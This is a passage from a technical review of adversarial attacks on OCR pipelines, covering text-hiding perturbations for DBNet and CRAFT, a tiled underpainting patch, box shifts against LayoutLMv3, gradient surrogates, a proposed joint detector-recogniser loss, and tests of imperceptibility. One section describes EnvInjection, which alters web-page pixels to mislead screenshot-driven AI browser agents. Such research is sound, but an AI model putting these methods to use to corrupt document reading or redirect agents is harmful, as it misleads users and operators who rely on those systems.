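A low loss doesn't guarantee that the word is hidden. If half of a word's pixels score 0.05 and the other half 0.25, the mean squared score is 0.033. If they all score 0.19, it is 0.036. The loss is lower in the first case, but only the second hides the word at DBNet's threshold of 0.2. A margin loss, max(0, P(p) − 0.2), avoids this problem, as it does for a recogniser's tokens, because only the pixels still above the threshold contribute.

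To make a detector find text, an attack has to push pixel scores above the threshold across one connected region of roughly the right shape, since a gap would split the word in two.

### Attacking through a smooth threshold

DBNet's hard threshold has no useful gradient, so an attacker might try the smooth curve that Liao and colleagues use in training:

B = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(P − T))).

P is a pixel's score, T is a threshold that the network predicts for that pixel, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Liao and colleagues set k to 50. For a pixel with T = 0.30, the curve gives these values:

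| Score P | Hard threshold | Smooth value B | Slope of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |
| 0.28 | 0 | 0.27 | 9.8 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| 0.32 | 1 | 0.73 | 9.8 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.000000000005 |

The slope of B is useful only near the threshold. At a score of 0.10, where faint text might start, it is about 5,500 times smaller than at the threshold of 0.30. At 0.90, a plausible score for clear print, it is practically zero. If the attacker's loss is the sum of B or its square, nearly all the gradient comes from pixels close to the threshold and almost none from the pixels whose scores must change most. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, B rounds to exactly 1 once P exceeds T by about 0.35, so a program that computes the slope as k·B(1 − B) gets zero.

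Training avoids this problem because Liao and colleagues use a logarithmic loss. For a text pixel the loss is −log B, and its derivative with respect to P is −k(1 − B). At a score of 0.10 this is almost −50, close to its maximum magnitude, so the pixels that are most wrong get the strongest correction. Far below the threshold, −log B is nearly equal to k(T − P), which is linear in the raw score. An attacker who takes the logarithm is therefore using roughly the same loss as one defined on the raw score map.

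Another reason the raw map is often the better choice is that the detector does not use T at inference, only the fixed threshold of 0.2. If an attack lowers a pixel's score to 0.25 where T is 0.30, B falls to 0.08 and the pixel seems hidden, but the detector still classifies it as text.

An attack that uses a smooth threshold can still work. In *Transfer adversarial attacks on scene text detection models*, Jiao, Wang and Zhang (2024) replaced hard binarisation in their attack loss with a differentiable function. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient into the next and keeps the attack's direction more stable. They report successful attacks on EAST, TextBoxes++, CRAFT and DBNet, with perturbations that transfer between models.

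In an earlier paper, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Deep Scene Text Detection*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2020) also attacked detectors of different designs. They tested four models and the text detector in Google's OCR engine, covering both segmentation-based detectors, which score pixels, and regression-based ones, which estimate box coordinates. Both kinds were vulnerable to perturbations that they describe as imperceptible, so the weakness is not limited to score maps. They do not state in the abstract how much text the detectors missed, so "vulnerable" could mean missing anything from a few words to all the text on a page.

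### A background pattern that hides text

In *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023) attack text detectors to stop people from using OCR to extract text from screenshots of paid novels or documents. Earlier methods mostly computed a separate perturbation for each image, which takes a lot of computation for a large site and may fail when someone captures only part of a page. According to Deng and colleagues, the attack by Wu and colleagues produced one perturbation for many images, but all the images had to be the same size.

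Their alternative changes the background behind the letters and leaves the letters' shape and colour alone. They compute one small square pattern and tile it across a page of any size. The same pattern works behind any text, and a partial screenshot still contains many copies of it.

The tile starts white, and the optimisation can only darken it, by at most 30 of the 255 grey levels. Deng and colleagues trained it for 100 iterations on CRAFT, with full access to the weights, using 516 screenshots of English web pages and documents and keeping another 80 for testing. In every iteration they resized the clean text at random, laid it over the tiled background, and resized the result again. The first resizing prepares the tile for different letter sizes, and the second for users who zoom. They widened the range of scales during training, ending with 60 to 200 per cent.

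Their main loss is the mean squared text score over the whole image, which is the hiding loss with a target of zero. A second loss compares CRAFT's internal features for the page with its features for the background alone and makes the two more alike. Attacks on classifiers often do the opposite and push the features of the altered image away from those of the clean one. On a text page this could backfire, because the same tile lies behind the letters and in the empty margins, and changing the features of an empty margin might make it look like text. (Their printed update rule adds the gradient step, although minimising a loss requires subtracting it. This is presumably a misprint.)

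Deng and colleagues measure visibility by how much the tile darkens the page on average, as a fraction of the full range. They describe 0.06 as a slight texture, 0.09 as acceptable and 0.12 as unpleasant, though still readable. The darkest tiles must have exceeded the stated per-pixel limit of 30/255, or 0.118, because a tile with every pixel at that limit would average just under 0.12 and be flat grey with no pattern.

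They tested the tile on CRAFT and on four other systems whose weights they did not use. They checked each detector's output on the clean pages and then used it as the correct answer. Recall is the share of text regions that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that contain text. The table gives both as fractions of their values on clean pages, for a tile of 30 by 30 pixels.

| System | Recall at 0.09 | Precision at 0.09 | Recall at 0.12 | Precision at 0.12 |
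|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| EasyOCR | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| PAN++ | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| PSENet | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| DBNet | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

The figure of 0.38 for PAN++ is doubtful, because Deng and colleagues give 0.08 for the same setting in another table.

The tile cuts CRAFT's recall to 3 per cent of its original level but works much less well on the other systems. EasyOCR kept 37 per cent of its recall, even though its detector is based on CRAFT and it is therefore a weak test of transfer between designs. The second loss and the first resizing step helped only moderately on the unseen systems. Without them, recall at 0.09 was 0.52 for EasyOCR and 0.90 for DBNet.

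With the tile applied, DBNet still found most of the text, but its precision fell to about a quarter because it also drew boxes around the background. The tile had been optimised to lower another detector's scores, but it raised DBNet's. Deng and colleagues count this as protection too, because a recogniser may turn the false boxes into meaningless text. The added text could frustrate someone copying a novel, but the original text would still be in the output.

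Deng and colleagues also tested the tile on two commercial services, Aliyun and Baidu, but give only examples, not rates. Both services located most of the characters correctly, but their transcriptions contained many spelling errors, and Baidu read many blank areas as text. These examples support the claim that the tile can corrupt what commercial systems read, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that it protects characters from detection.

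The tests under realistic conditions used CRAFT, so they show how well the tile survives changes to the image, not how well it transfers to other detectors. Deng and colleagues imitated partial screenshots by putting the tiled background behind the central part of four illustrated news pages. CRAFT missed most of the characters in that part and found most of those outside it. In a separate test with six text colours, recall stayed below 1 per cent, although all the training text was black. Very small letters were harder to hide.

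They tested scaling on 20 screenshots at sizes between 60 and 200 per cent. The attack was weakest at 60 per cent, where recall was still about 71 per cent lower than on clean pages with the 0.09 tile and 94 per cent lower with the 0.12 tile. They tried no smaller sizes because the commercial OCR they checked made many errors on ordinary text at 50 per cent. JPEG compression also weakened the 0.09 tile, though less than shrinking to 60 per cent did. The fraction of recall that remained rose from 0.039 without compression to 0.085 at quality 100 and 0.209 at quality 50.

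Screenshots get scaled and compressed in ordinary use, but someone who knows about the tile could also remove it deliberately. If the tile can change each pixel by at most 30 grey levels, a white background never gets darker than level 225, so a program that turns every pixel above level 220 white would erase the pattern and leave black letters almost unchanged. Deng and colleagues do not test against this kind of cleaning. Cleaning coloured or illustrated pages would be harder, but on plain black text the protection probably works only against people who don't try to remove it.

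It's also unclear whether adversarial patterns are the best way to protect text. *AIRRI* (2026) finds that ordinary image-level changes generally cause larger and more consistent reading errors. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the ordinary changes covered the whole rendered document, while the adversarial methods changed only selected text regions. The best adversarial method in the comparison, ADBA, did better than the ordinary changes on one system, GOT-OCR2. It was strongest with a budget of 64/255, about twice the limit for the underpainting tile.

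### From a found box to a read word

Detection scores measure only how well a system finds text, which is the first stage of reading it. *A3S* (2023) reports that in ordinary scene text research, work on finding text regions has improved detection, but the accuracy of the whole reading process is still insufficient. An attacker who wants to hide text only needs to defeat detection, but making a system read faint text requires a loss that combines detection and recognition.

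The position of the box matters too, and a perturbation can move a box without removing it. EAST merges overlapping proposals by averaging their coordinates, weighted by their scores. Suppose that one proposal puts the left edge of a word at pixel 100 and another puts it at pixel 120, both with a score of 0.9. The merged edge is at 110. If a perturbation lowers the first score to 0.6 and both proposals still pass the threshold, the edge moves to

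(0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 120) / 1.5 = 112.

The crop now starts two pixels further right. Zhou and colleagues note that the averaging has a stabilising effect on video. It makes sudden jumps less likely, but it also lets an attacker move a box gradually by changing the scores.

### What shifted boxes do to later stages

Many document systems reuse the boxes after reading the text. In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen and Le (2025) study models that extract fields or answer questions using the words and their positions from OCR, often together with the page image. On a receipt, for instance, a number's position helps show whether it is the total or the price of one item.

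They limit each shift by intersection over union (IoU), the area the old and new boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In most tests the IoU must stay at or above 0.6, which lets a box slide sideways by up to 25 per cent of its width. A limit of 0.9 allows about 5 per cent.

The random attack moves a box in one of four directions or slightly resizes it. The gradient attack needs a surrogate because the models convert coordinates into discrete codes that block the gradient. Nguyen and Le train a small network to predict each box from the model's internal representation of the text. They then change that representation in ten PGD steps to increase the model's error, convert the result back into boxes, and correct any box that breaks the IoU limit.

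Their main target is LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a document's text, the text's position and the page image. The table shows how many points its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell on three datasets when the attacks moved the boxes of whole lines. FUNSD contains scanned forms, and the other two contain receipts.

| Attack | FUNSD, random | FUNSD, gradient | CORD, random | CORD, gradient | SROIE, random | SROIE, gradient |
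|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 7.9 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Boxes and the pixels inside them | 16.2 | 13.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.9 | 29.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 23.4 | 28.2 |

When only the boxes move, the gradient attack does clearly more damage than random shifts. Nguyen and Le conclude that it outperforms random shifts in all the models they tested, but some of their results contradict this. On FUNSD, random shifts did more harm when the pixels moved with the boxes. Random shifts also did slightly more harm to another model, GeoLayoutLM, when only the boxes moved (1.14 points against 0.87). The gradient attack's advantage almost disappears on FUNSD when the text changes as well.

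Wrong characters often lower scores more than wrong positions do. Randomly replacing a tenth of the characters, without moving any boxes, lowered LayoutLMv3's score on SROIE by 20.8 points. On DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, the same text changes lowered the answer score by 34.5 points, while random box shifts lowered it by 0.1.

Gradients helped most when the limit on moving boxes was tight. With an IoU of at least 0.9, random shifts lowered LayoutLMv3's score on FUNSD by only 0.5 points, while the gradient attack lowered it by 6.5. Part of that gap may come from errors in the surrogate's predicted boxes, which overlapped the true ones on FUNSD with an average IoU of only 0.89 and may have done damage before the attack moved them. Loosening the limit to 0.75 let the boxes move almost three times as far but increased the gradient attack's effect only to 6.6 points. Testing LayoutLMv3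 on the predicted boxes without any attack would show how much of the 6.5 points comes from prediction error.

Nguyen and Le move the boxes after OCR has finished, so their results show how sensitive later models are to misplaced boxes, but not whether an attacker could cause the same shifts by changing pixels in the original image. Their boxes-only test also keeps the text correct, whereas if a box slid right by a quarter of its width before recognition, OPEN could be read as PEN.

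## Differentiable surrogates for a whole OCR pipeline

To make a pipeline output a chosen string, an attacker has to control both where the detector puts the box and what the recogniser reads inside it. The code between the two networks blocks the gradient, so the attacker needs a surrogate that covers both stages.

### What a surrogate has to match

Let F be the target, which turns an image into a string. A surrogate G is a differentiable function of the same image, with an output that the attacker can score with a loss J. The attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

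minimise J(G(x + δ), t′), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε,

and then checks whether F(x + δ) is the chosen string t′. A low loss on G is worth nothing if this check fails.

One way to build G is to train it to give the same outputs as F. Khondaker and Ray (2024), in *Learning Instance-Specific Parameters of Black-Box Models Using Differentiable Surrogates*, do this for an image denoiser, because they want gradients that tell them how to set its controls. Without those controls, their training objective is

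minimise Σᵢ L(G(xᵢ; ω), F(xᵢ)) over the weights ω,

where L measures the difference between the two outputs on input xᵢ.

Similar outputs do not guarantee similar gradients, though. Suppose an OCR engine's confidence in a word is 0.5 + 0.2p, where p is the brightness of one pixel, between 0 and 1. A surrogate that computes 0.5 + 0.2p + 0.01 sin(100p) is never off by more than 0.01. But its slope is 0.2 + cos(100p), which ranges from −0.8 to 1.2 and is negative for more than 40 per cent of brightness values, while the engine's slope is always 0.2. An attacker who followed the surrogate's gradient to raise the engine's confidence would often darken the pixel when they should brighten it.

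### Four kinds of surrogate

When the target's weights are secret, an attacker can use an open model of the same family. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020), Chen and Xu used full access to one OCR model to compute targeted attacks with perturbations that look like watermarks. They tested 158 pairs of original and target text and report a high success rate on that model. Some of the images also fooled Tesseract, which they had not used to compute the attacks. This shows that such transfer can happen, but not how often.

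If the weights are public and only the surrounding code is hard to differentiate, the attacker can extract the engine's own networks and drop the code between them. Song and Shmatikov did this with Tesseract's recogniser. Their copy had no page layout analysis, the step that finds the lines of text. To attack a whole email, they cut the relevant lines out of the page image, computed a perturbation for each line, and put the lines back. Tesseract then had to find the same lines again, and in the published examples it did. This is easy for black print on a white page, where a faint perturbation inside a line hardly affects where Tesseract finds the line. In a photograph, a neural detector finds the text, and the same perturbation can change the detector's scores.

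An attacker can also train a new network to imitate the engine, using the engine's outputs as labels. This requires many queries but no access to the engine's weights.

The last kind of surrogate is a smooth formula that replaces one step that is hard to differentiate, and only while the program computes the gradient. The rest of the pipeline stays the same.

A surrogate for a whole pipeline will usually combine several of these. *OCR-VQGAN* (Rodriguez, Vazquez and colleagues, 2022) describes the open-source engine EasyOCR as a CRAFT detector followed by a CRNN recogniser. Someone attacking EasyOCR could load both networks' weights and approximate pixel rounding with a smooth formula. Someone attacking a closed service could use the same two networks, but only as an open model that may or may not resemble the target.

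### Rounding in the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues call the smooth-formula method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The program runs the real step g in the forward pass, so the loss matches that of the real pipeline. In the backward pass, it uses the derivative of a smooth function that resembles g. Some steps, such as rounding and JPEG compression, barely change the image, so the identity function, whose derivative is 1, is a good enough substitute. If f is the rest of the pipeline, the gradient of J(f(g(x))) with respect to x then becomes the gradient of J(f(z)) with respect to z, computed at z = g(x).

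Take a pixel at grey level 128 that the program must save as a whole number.

| Change before rounding | Saved value | Change after rounding | True derivative | Substituted derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 128 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 129 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker's loss falls by 2 for each grey level the pixel rises. The substituted derivative predicts a fall of 0.8 for a change of 0.4 and 1.2 for a change of 0.6, while the real falls are 0 and 2. Both predictions are wrong, but both point in the right direction, which is enough for an attack that takes many steps. If each step adds 0.4, the unrounded pixel goes through 128.4, 128.8, 129.2, 129.6 and 130. The recogniser receives 128, 129, 129, 130 and 130, so the loss has fallen by 4 after five steps, whereas the true derivative, which is zero, would have left the pixel at 128.

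The program has to keep the unrounded value between steps. If it kept only the saved value, each step would start again from 128 and the pixel would stay there.

Rounding hardly matters at the perturbation budgets that most attack papers use. For example, PGD that starts from an ordinary image file and takes steps of 2 grey levels produces only whole grey levels, which rounding doesn't change. The substitute derivative for rounding is useful for attacks that look for the smallest possible change, such as the perturbations of less than one grey level that Beerens and Higham found for TrOCR.

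The forward pass should stay exact. In the example above, a program that skipped rounding in both passes would report a fall of 0.8 after the first step, although the saved file had not changed. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Even when the approximation is used only in the backward pass, each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

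Athalye and colleagues tested a defence called thermometer encoding, which compares each pixel with a series of thresholds and passes on the resulting ones and zeros, much as the box code in the text detector DBNet compares each score with 0.2. In its designers' own attack, an image classifier with this defence kept 50 per cent accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 1 per cent at about half that budget.

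The method needs a smooth function that resembles the step, but some steps in an OCR pipeline have no obvious one. For example, the code that groups pixels into regions takes a score map and returns a list of boxes whose length varies between images, so the identity function cannot serve as its surrogate.

### Training a network to imitate an OCR engine

Randika, Ray and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of an imitation surrogate for OCR in *Unknown-box Approximation to Improve Optical Character Recognition Performance*. Their goal was to help existing engines read difficult images, such as badly printed receipts, not to attack them. They trained a preprocessor, a network that takes a greyscale image and outputs an altered version for the engine to read. Training it required the gradient of the engine's errors with respect to the image. The engines were Tesseract and EasyOCR, which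 they treated as black boxes even though both are open source.

The surrogate was a CRNN, and training alternated between two updates. In the first, the preprocessor produced an image g, and the program made two copies of g with random noise added. It sent both copies to the engine and to the CRNN, then adjusted the CRNN to reduce its CTC loss on the strings the engine returned, rather than on the correct text. If the engine misread TOTAL as T0TAL, the CRNN learned to make the same mistake.

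The second update froze the CRNN and adjusted the preprocessor to minimise

Q = L_CTC(CRNN(g), true text) + β · MSE(g, white image),

where MSE is the mean squared difference and β was 1. The MSE term pushes the preprocessor to erase everything. The CTC term resists wherever erasing would remove part of a letter, so in principle only the background disappears.

The noise lets the surrogate learn how the engine reacts to small changes. Trained only on g, the CRNN would learn one string for that image and nothing about which nearby images produce a different one. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.05 of the full pixel range, or about 13 grey levels, which is similar to a typical attack budget.

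Randika and colleagues tested on 417 images cut from receipts and on 5,000 synthetic images of single words. The table shows the percentage of words each engine read correctly.

| Engine and images | No preprocessing | Imitation surrogate | Gradient estimated from queries | Preprocessor trained for the other engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract, receipts | 54.51 | 83.36 | 69.17 | 60.94 |
| Tesseract, single words | 18.52 | 64.94 | 27.76 | 21.64 |
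| EasyOCR, receipts | 29.69 | 67.97 | 46.63 | 40.44 |
| EasyOCR, single words | 44.80 | 57.48 | 47.02 | 47.14 |

The surrogate raised accuracy in all four cases, by 13 to 46 percentage points. Character error rates also fell, on receipts from 26 to 9 per cent for Tesseract and from 44 to 16 per cent for EasyOCR. Randika and colleagues tried six other preprocessing methods on the receipts, and the best results were 67 per cent of words read correctly with Tesseract and 38 per cent with EasyOCR. The comparison somewhat favours the new preprocessor, because the other methods were not designed for either engine and those that needed training used weights learned on other images.

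This is good evidence that a CRNN can learn useful gradients for an engine without access to its internals. The CRNN method also did better than the one in the fourth column, which uses no surrogate and estimates the gradient by adding noise to the image and measuring how the engine's errors change. That method used ten noisy copies per image, compared with two for the CRNN method, and took 79 hours to train with EasyOCR, compared with 19. Using more copies would improve the gradient estimates but make training even slower.

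The last column shows that a preprocessor trained for one engine still helped the other, but gave only 7 to 28 per cent of the gain from a preprocessor trained for the second engine. Most of what the preprocessor had learned was specific to one engine, which is less encouraging for attacks that rely on transferring a perturbation.

Imitation was also no more effective when the surrogate and the OCR engine shared a design. The surrogate and EasyOCR's recogniser are both CRNNs, but on single words the surrogate removed only about 23 per cent of EasyOCR's errors, compared with 57 per cent of Tesseract's.

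Randika and colleagues conclude from the similar accuracy of the CRNN and the engine on the test words that the CRNN approximated the engine's reading ability well. Accuracy is a loose measure of imitation, because two readers who each get 60 per cent of the words right might both be right on as few as 20 per cent of them. A stricter test would count how often the CRNN gives the same string as the engine, especially when the engine is wrong.

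Reversing the aim of the CTC term would turn this method into an attack, but the results show little about how well the attack would work. The preprocessor could change pixels without limit, while an attacker has to stay within a perturbation budget. The preprocessor also had to learn changes that help across thousands of images, which limits how far it can exploit the surrogate's errors on any one of them. An attacker usually optimises a single image, so may well find changes that fool the surrogate but not the engine.

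The number of queries is another problem. Sun and colleagues object that imitating a document-reading VLM would require a large labelled corpus. The engine supplies the labels, but each one requires a call. Labelling two noisy copies of each of 50,000 word images in each of 50 rounds of training takes 5 million calls. With open-source software, these take only computing time, but a commercial provider would charge for them and would probably notice.

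The attacker may also have to keep calling the OCR pipeline during the attack. Khondaker and Ray got significantly better results from a surrogate that they kept updating while they tuned the denoiser than from one that they trained once and froze. The same is likely to hold for OCR, because an attack moves the image away from those the surrogate was trained on.

The CRNN also can't find text, a limit that matters most for a whole pipeline. Randika and colleagues cropped the words for it using boxes from the labelled data, and they note that it therefore cannot fully replace an OCR engine.

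### Imitating one step: from web page to screenshot

An attacker can also train a network to imitate a single step of a pipeline. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), also known as WebInject, changes the pixels of a web page to mislead AI agents that operate a browser from screenshots. The screenshot's pixels differ from those the browser produced because the computer converts the colours using the monitor's colour profile, and this conversion has no usable gradient.

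For each monitor, Wang and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs an image of the same size as its input, to reproduce the conversion. They used 16,240 pairs of before-and-after images. Profiles for many monitors are public, so an attacker can produce such pairs without owning the monitor.

With this surrogate, the attack succeeded in 96 to 98 per cent of cases on five models. It never succeeded when the perturbation was computed on the screenshot and added directly to the web page, ignoring the conversion. An image-processing step that looks trivial to a person can therefore make a perturbation useless, at least when the agent must produce one exact action.

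The comparison does not show that a trained network was necessary, because Wang and colleagues did not test the method of Athalye and colleagues, which would use the real colour conversion in the forward pass and the identity in the backward pass. The conversion is a good candidate for this method, which needs no training, because it treats each pixel separately and leaves the page looking much the same. Wang and colleagues' U-Net replaced the conversion in both passes and still worked, presumably because a colour conversion is easy to imitate accurately.

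### One loss for detector and recogniser

A short literature search found no published attack that sends gradients through both a text detector and a recogniser. The loss below therefore combines parts from published work, and the combination has not been tested.

For a pipeline to output the string t′, the detector has to find the right box b and the recogniser has to read t′ inside it. If both events had probabilities, the probability of the output would be their product, and its negative logarithm would be a sum:

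−log P(t′) = −log P(b found) − log P(t′ | crop at b).

The second term is the recogniser's CTC loss. The detector gives no single probability for a box, so one of the losses on its score map has to take the place of the first term. Adding the squared size of the perturbation, as Song and Shmatikov do, gives the joint loss:

L(δ) = λ_D · L_det(D(x + δ)) + λ_R · L_CTC(R(C(x + δ, b)), t′) + λ_P · ‖δ‖₂².

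D is the detector's network, C crops box b and resizes it to the recogniser's input size, R is the recogniser, and the three λs are weights. An attacker who uses PGD with a fixed budget can drop the last term, because the projection already limits the perturbation.

The detector term depends on the attack's aim. If the aim is to make faint text readable, the term should raise the scores where the text lies. If the aim is to turn "hire" into "fire", it should keep the score map close to that of the clean image, so that the box stays where it was.

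The weights also have to correct for differences in scale between the loss terms. In the earlier example, the core of the word OPEN covers 2,000 pixels. If each pixel adds 0.5 to the detector term, the sum is 1,000, while the CTC loss of a short word might be around 10. The attack would then optimize almost entirely against the detector. Averaging over the pixels reduces the detector term to 0.5 and makes the weights easier to choose.

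### Gradients through the crop

The recogniser needs a strip of fixed height, so C usually has to read the image at points that lie between pixels. Bilinear interpolation does this with a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. For a point that lies a fraction p of the way from one column to the next and a fraction q of the way from one row to the next, the value is

v = (1 − p)(1 − q)·I₀₀ + p(1 − q)·I₁₀ + (1 − p)q·I₀₁ + pq·I₁₁,

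where the first index of I counts columns and the second counts rows.

The derivative of v with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight. With p = 0.25 and q = 0.5, the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. If the recogniser's loss has a gradient of 2 at this point of the crop, the gradients for the four image pixels are 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25. If a pixel contributes to several points, its gradient is the sum of the contributions from each. The same formula works for a tilted box, since only the positions of the points change.

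The value v also has a derivative with respect to p, so an attacker could compute how the loss would change if the box moved right. The chain of derivatives breaks one step earlier, at the code that turns the score map into coordinates. The simplest solution is to treat the box as a constant while computing the gradient.

However, the box can't stay constant for the whole attack, because the growing perturbation can move it. Even a four-pixel shift is more than the width of one of Tesseract's frames. The attacker therefore has to run the real detector and box code on the altered image, ideally at every step, and use the new box for the next gradient.

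This makes the loss jump whenever the box jumps, and the gradient does not reflect these jumps. Athalye and colleagues defeated a defence based on random cropping and rescaling by optimising the average loss over many random transformations. An attacker could adapt this method to OCR by randomly shifting the box by a few pixels and averaging the gradients. The resulting perturbation should still work when the box moves slightly, though it may need to be larger.

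The detector returns no box for some images, such as a page whose text is too faint. The attacker can then crop at the planned position until the detector returns a box there. If the detector splits the word into two boxes, the recogniser reads two strips, and the CTC loss for the whole word no longer reflects the pipeline's output.

EAST provides part of the missing gradient because it computes the edges of merged boxes as score-weighted averages. These averages have a useful derivative with respect to the scores as long as EAST keeps merging the same proposals.

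The surrogate must also shrink the crop the same way as the target. Wang and colleagues replaced the image library's resizing with a differentiable version from a deep-learning framework, which does not always give the same result. Shrinking a strip proportionally from 96 to 32 pixels high places the sampling points three pixels apart. With plain bilinear sampling, these points can fall exactly on pixel centres, so eight of every nine pixels receive no gradient and the attack leaves them unchanged. Many programs average over a wider area when they shrink an image. If the target averages each three-by-three block, a change of 9 grey levels in the one sampled pixel becomes a change of 1.

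### A frozen detector as a measure of legibility

The detector term can use the detector's inner layers instead of its final score map. Rodriguez and colleagues used the inner layers of CRAFT to train an image generator to draw readable text. They started with VQGAN, which compresses an image into codes for small patches and then rebuilds it. When VQGAN rebuilt diagrams from research papers, the labels came out garbled.

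They passed the original and the rebuilt image through a copy of CRAFT with frozen weights and compared the features, the numbers that its layers compute at each position:

L_ocr = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖yₗ(p) − ŷₗ(p)‖₂².

The index l runs over the layers, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of a layer, and yₗ(p) and ŷₗ(p) are the normalised features of the two images at position p. They also used this formula as their test measure, OCR-SIM. They combined this loss with LPIPS, an older measure of visual difference based on a network trained on photographs. A third measure, FID, compares the overall statistics of the two sets of images and was not used in training. Lower values are better for all three measures, including OCR-SIM, despite its name.

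| Weight of CRAFT loss | Weight of LPIPS loss | OCR-SIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.18 | 0.15 | 4.37 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 1.69 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 2.10 |

The improvement in OCR-SIM is partly circular, because the network was trained on that same measure. The LPIPS and FID results are more convincing. Training on CRAFT features alone gave a better LPIPS score than training on LPIPS itself, and FID roughly halved. The advantage did not fully carry over to photographs of signs, which the network had not seen in training. Its OCR-SIM on those was 1.26, slightly worse than the 1.17 of an older image encoder.

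This loss has an advantage over the score map for an attacker who wants faint text to be found. It compares the faint text with a clear version of the same words at several layers, so it still gives a gradient when the final scores are close to zero. But it does not measure whether a recogniser can read the text, and Rodriguez and colleagues never ran one on the rebuilt images to check. CRAFT was trained to find characters, not to tell them apart, so an F in place of the E in OPEN might raise the loss very little. A joint loss therefore still needs the recogniser term.

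### When the terms pull against each other

Turning "hire" into "fire" requires changing the strokes of the first letter. The detector also uses those strokes to detect the character, so weakening them can lower the detection score and shrink or split the box. The gradients of the recognition and detection terms then point in conflicting directions.

In an example with two pixels, the detector term has the gradient (3, −1) and the recogniser term has (−2, 2). With equal weights the sum is (1, 1), and a PGD step darkens both pixels by one small unit. To a first approximation, the detector's loss falls by 2 and the recogniser's stays the same. If the attacker doubles the recogniser's weight, the sum becomes (−1, 3), and the step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The recogniser's loss then falls by 4, but the detector's rises by 4.

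In published experiments, adding a loss term has sometimes interfered with the attack's other goals and sometimes helped them. Randika and colleagues found that some dark text came out bleached, which they attributed to the term that rewards a white image. In Rodriguez and colleagues' results, a small weight on LPIPS improved even the CRAFT measure, from 0.50 to 0.42, but a larger weight lost most of that gain.

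A margin loss can reduce the conflict between detector and recogniser. If the attacker wants the detector to find a region, the term max(0, 0.25 − P) is zero for every pixel whose score P is at least 0.25, a little above DBNet's threshold of 0.2. While all the scores stay at or above 0.25, the detector does not affect the attack step, and the recogniser term can use the whole perturbation budget.

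The total loss can also fall while the attack gets worse. If the recogniser's loss drops from 10 to 2 and the detector's rises from 0.5 to 3, the sum improves from 10.5 to 5, but the detector may no longer find the word. The attacker therefore has to check the full pipeline's output at regular intervals, and with a closed target each check uses a query.

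## What counts as imperceptible on text images

Whatever loss an attacker minimises, a fixed budget or a distance term must keep the perturbation small. Papers often call the result "imperceptible" without testing it on human viewers. The word covers four different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What viewers should do | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: nobody can see the change | Compare the original and altered images for as long as they like and say which is altered | They do no better than guessing |
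| Innocent-looking: people see it but think it ordinary | Look through altered pages mixed with genuine pages that carry similar marks, and pick out any that seem tampered with | They pick altered pages no more often than genuine ones |
| Readable: people can still read the original text | Type out the text from altered and from clean images | They are about as accurate on both |
| Unnoticed: people miss the change in a short look | See each image briefly, then report anything odd | They report altered images no more often than clean ones |

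An invisible change also meets the other three descriptions, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a coffee stain on an invoice is visible, even though it looks innocent and leaves the text readable.

Showing that a change is invisible takes the most data, because it means showing that viewers can't detect it. If viewers spot the altered image in a tenth of the trials and guess with even odds in the rest, they will be right 55 per cent of the time. With 100 trials, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so that result would look like guessing. With 1,000 trials, the margin falls to about 3 points, which is small enough to tell the two apart. The display matters too, since a pattern that blurs into the background on a phone may be obvious at double size on a monitor.

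*Benign Adversarial Attack* (2021) had 77 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each read 450 images of characters with adversarial perturbations or random noise at eight strengths. The workers read the adversarially perturbed characters very well, but their accuracy fell sharply as the random noise increased. This is good evidence that the adversarial perturbations left the characters readable. The paper explains the result by saying that the perturbations "remain imperceptible to human", but a reading test cannot show whether people noticed them.

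Other descriptions don't involve a viewer. Song and Shmatikov say that their perturbations affect a tiny fraction of the pixels, in a small part of the image, but a change that small can still be visible, as a full stop is. For attacks that alter characters in a text, *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) finds that researchers have enforced legibility only loosely, using intuitions such as a limit of one or two changed characters.

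### The same budget on gravel and on paper

Most text images have white backgrounds. Chen, Sun and Xu point out in *FAWA* (2020) that perturbations from existing attacks are too obvious to hide against such backgrounds.

A perturbation with a budget of 16/255 can brighten a random half of the pixels by 16 grey levels and darken the other half by 16. In a photograph of gravel whose grey levels average 128 with a standard deviation of 40, this raises the standard deviation to √(40² + 16²), or about 43. Few people would notice this 8 per cent increase in unevenness without the original photograph beside the altered one.

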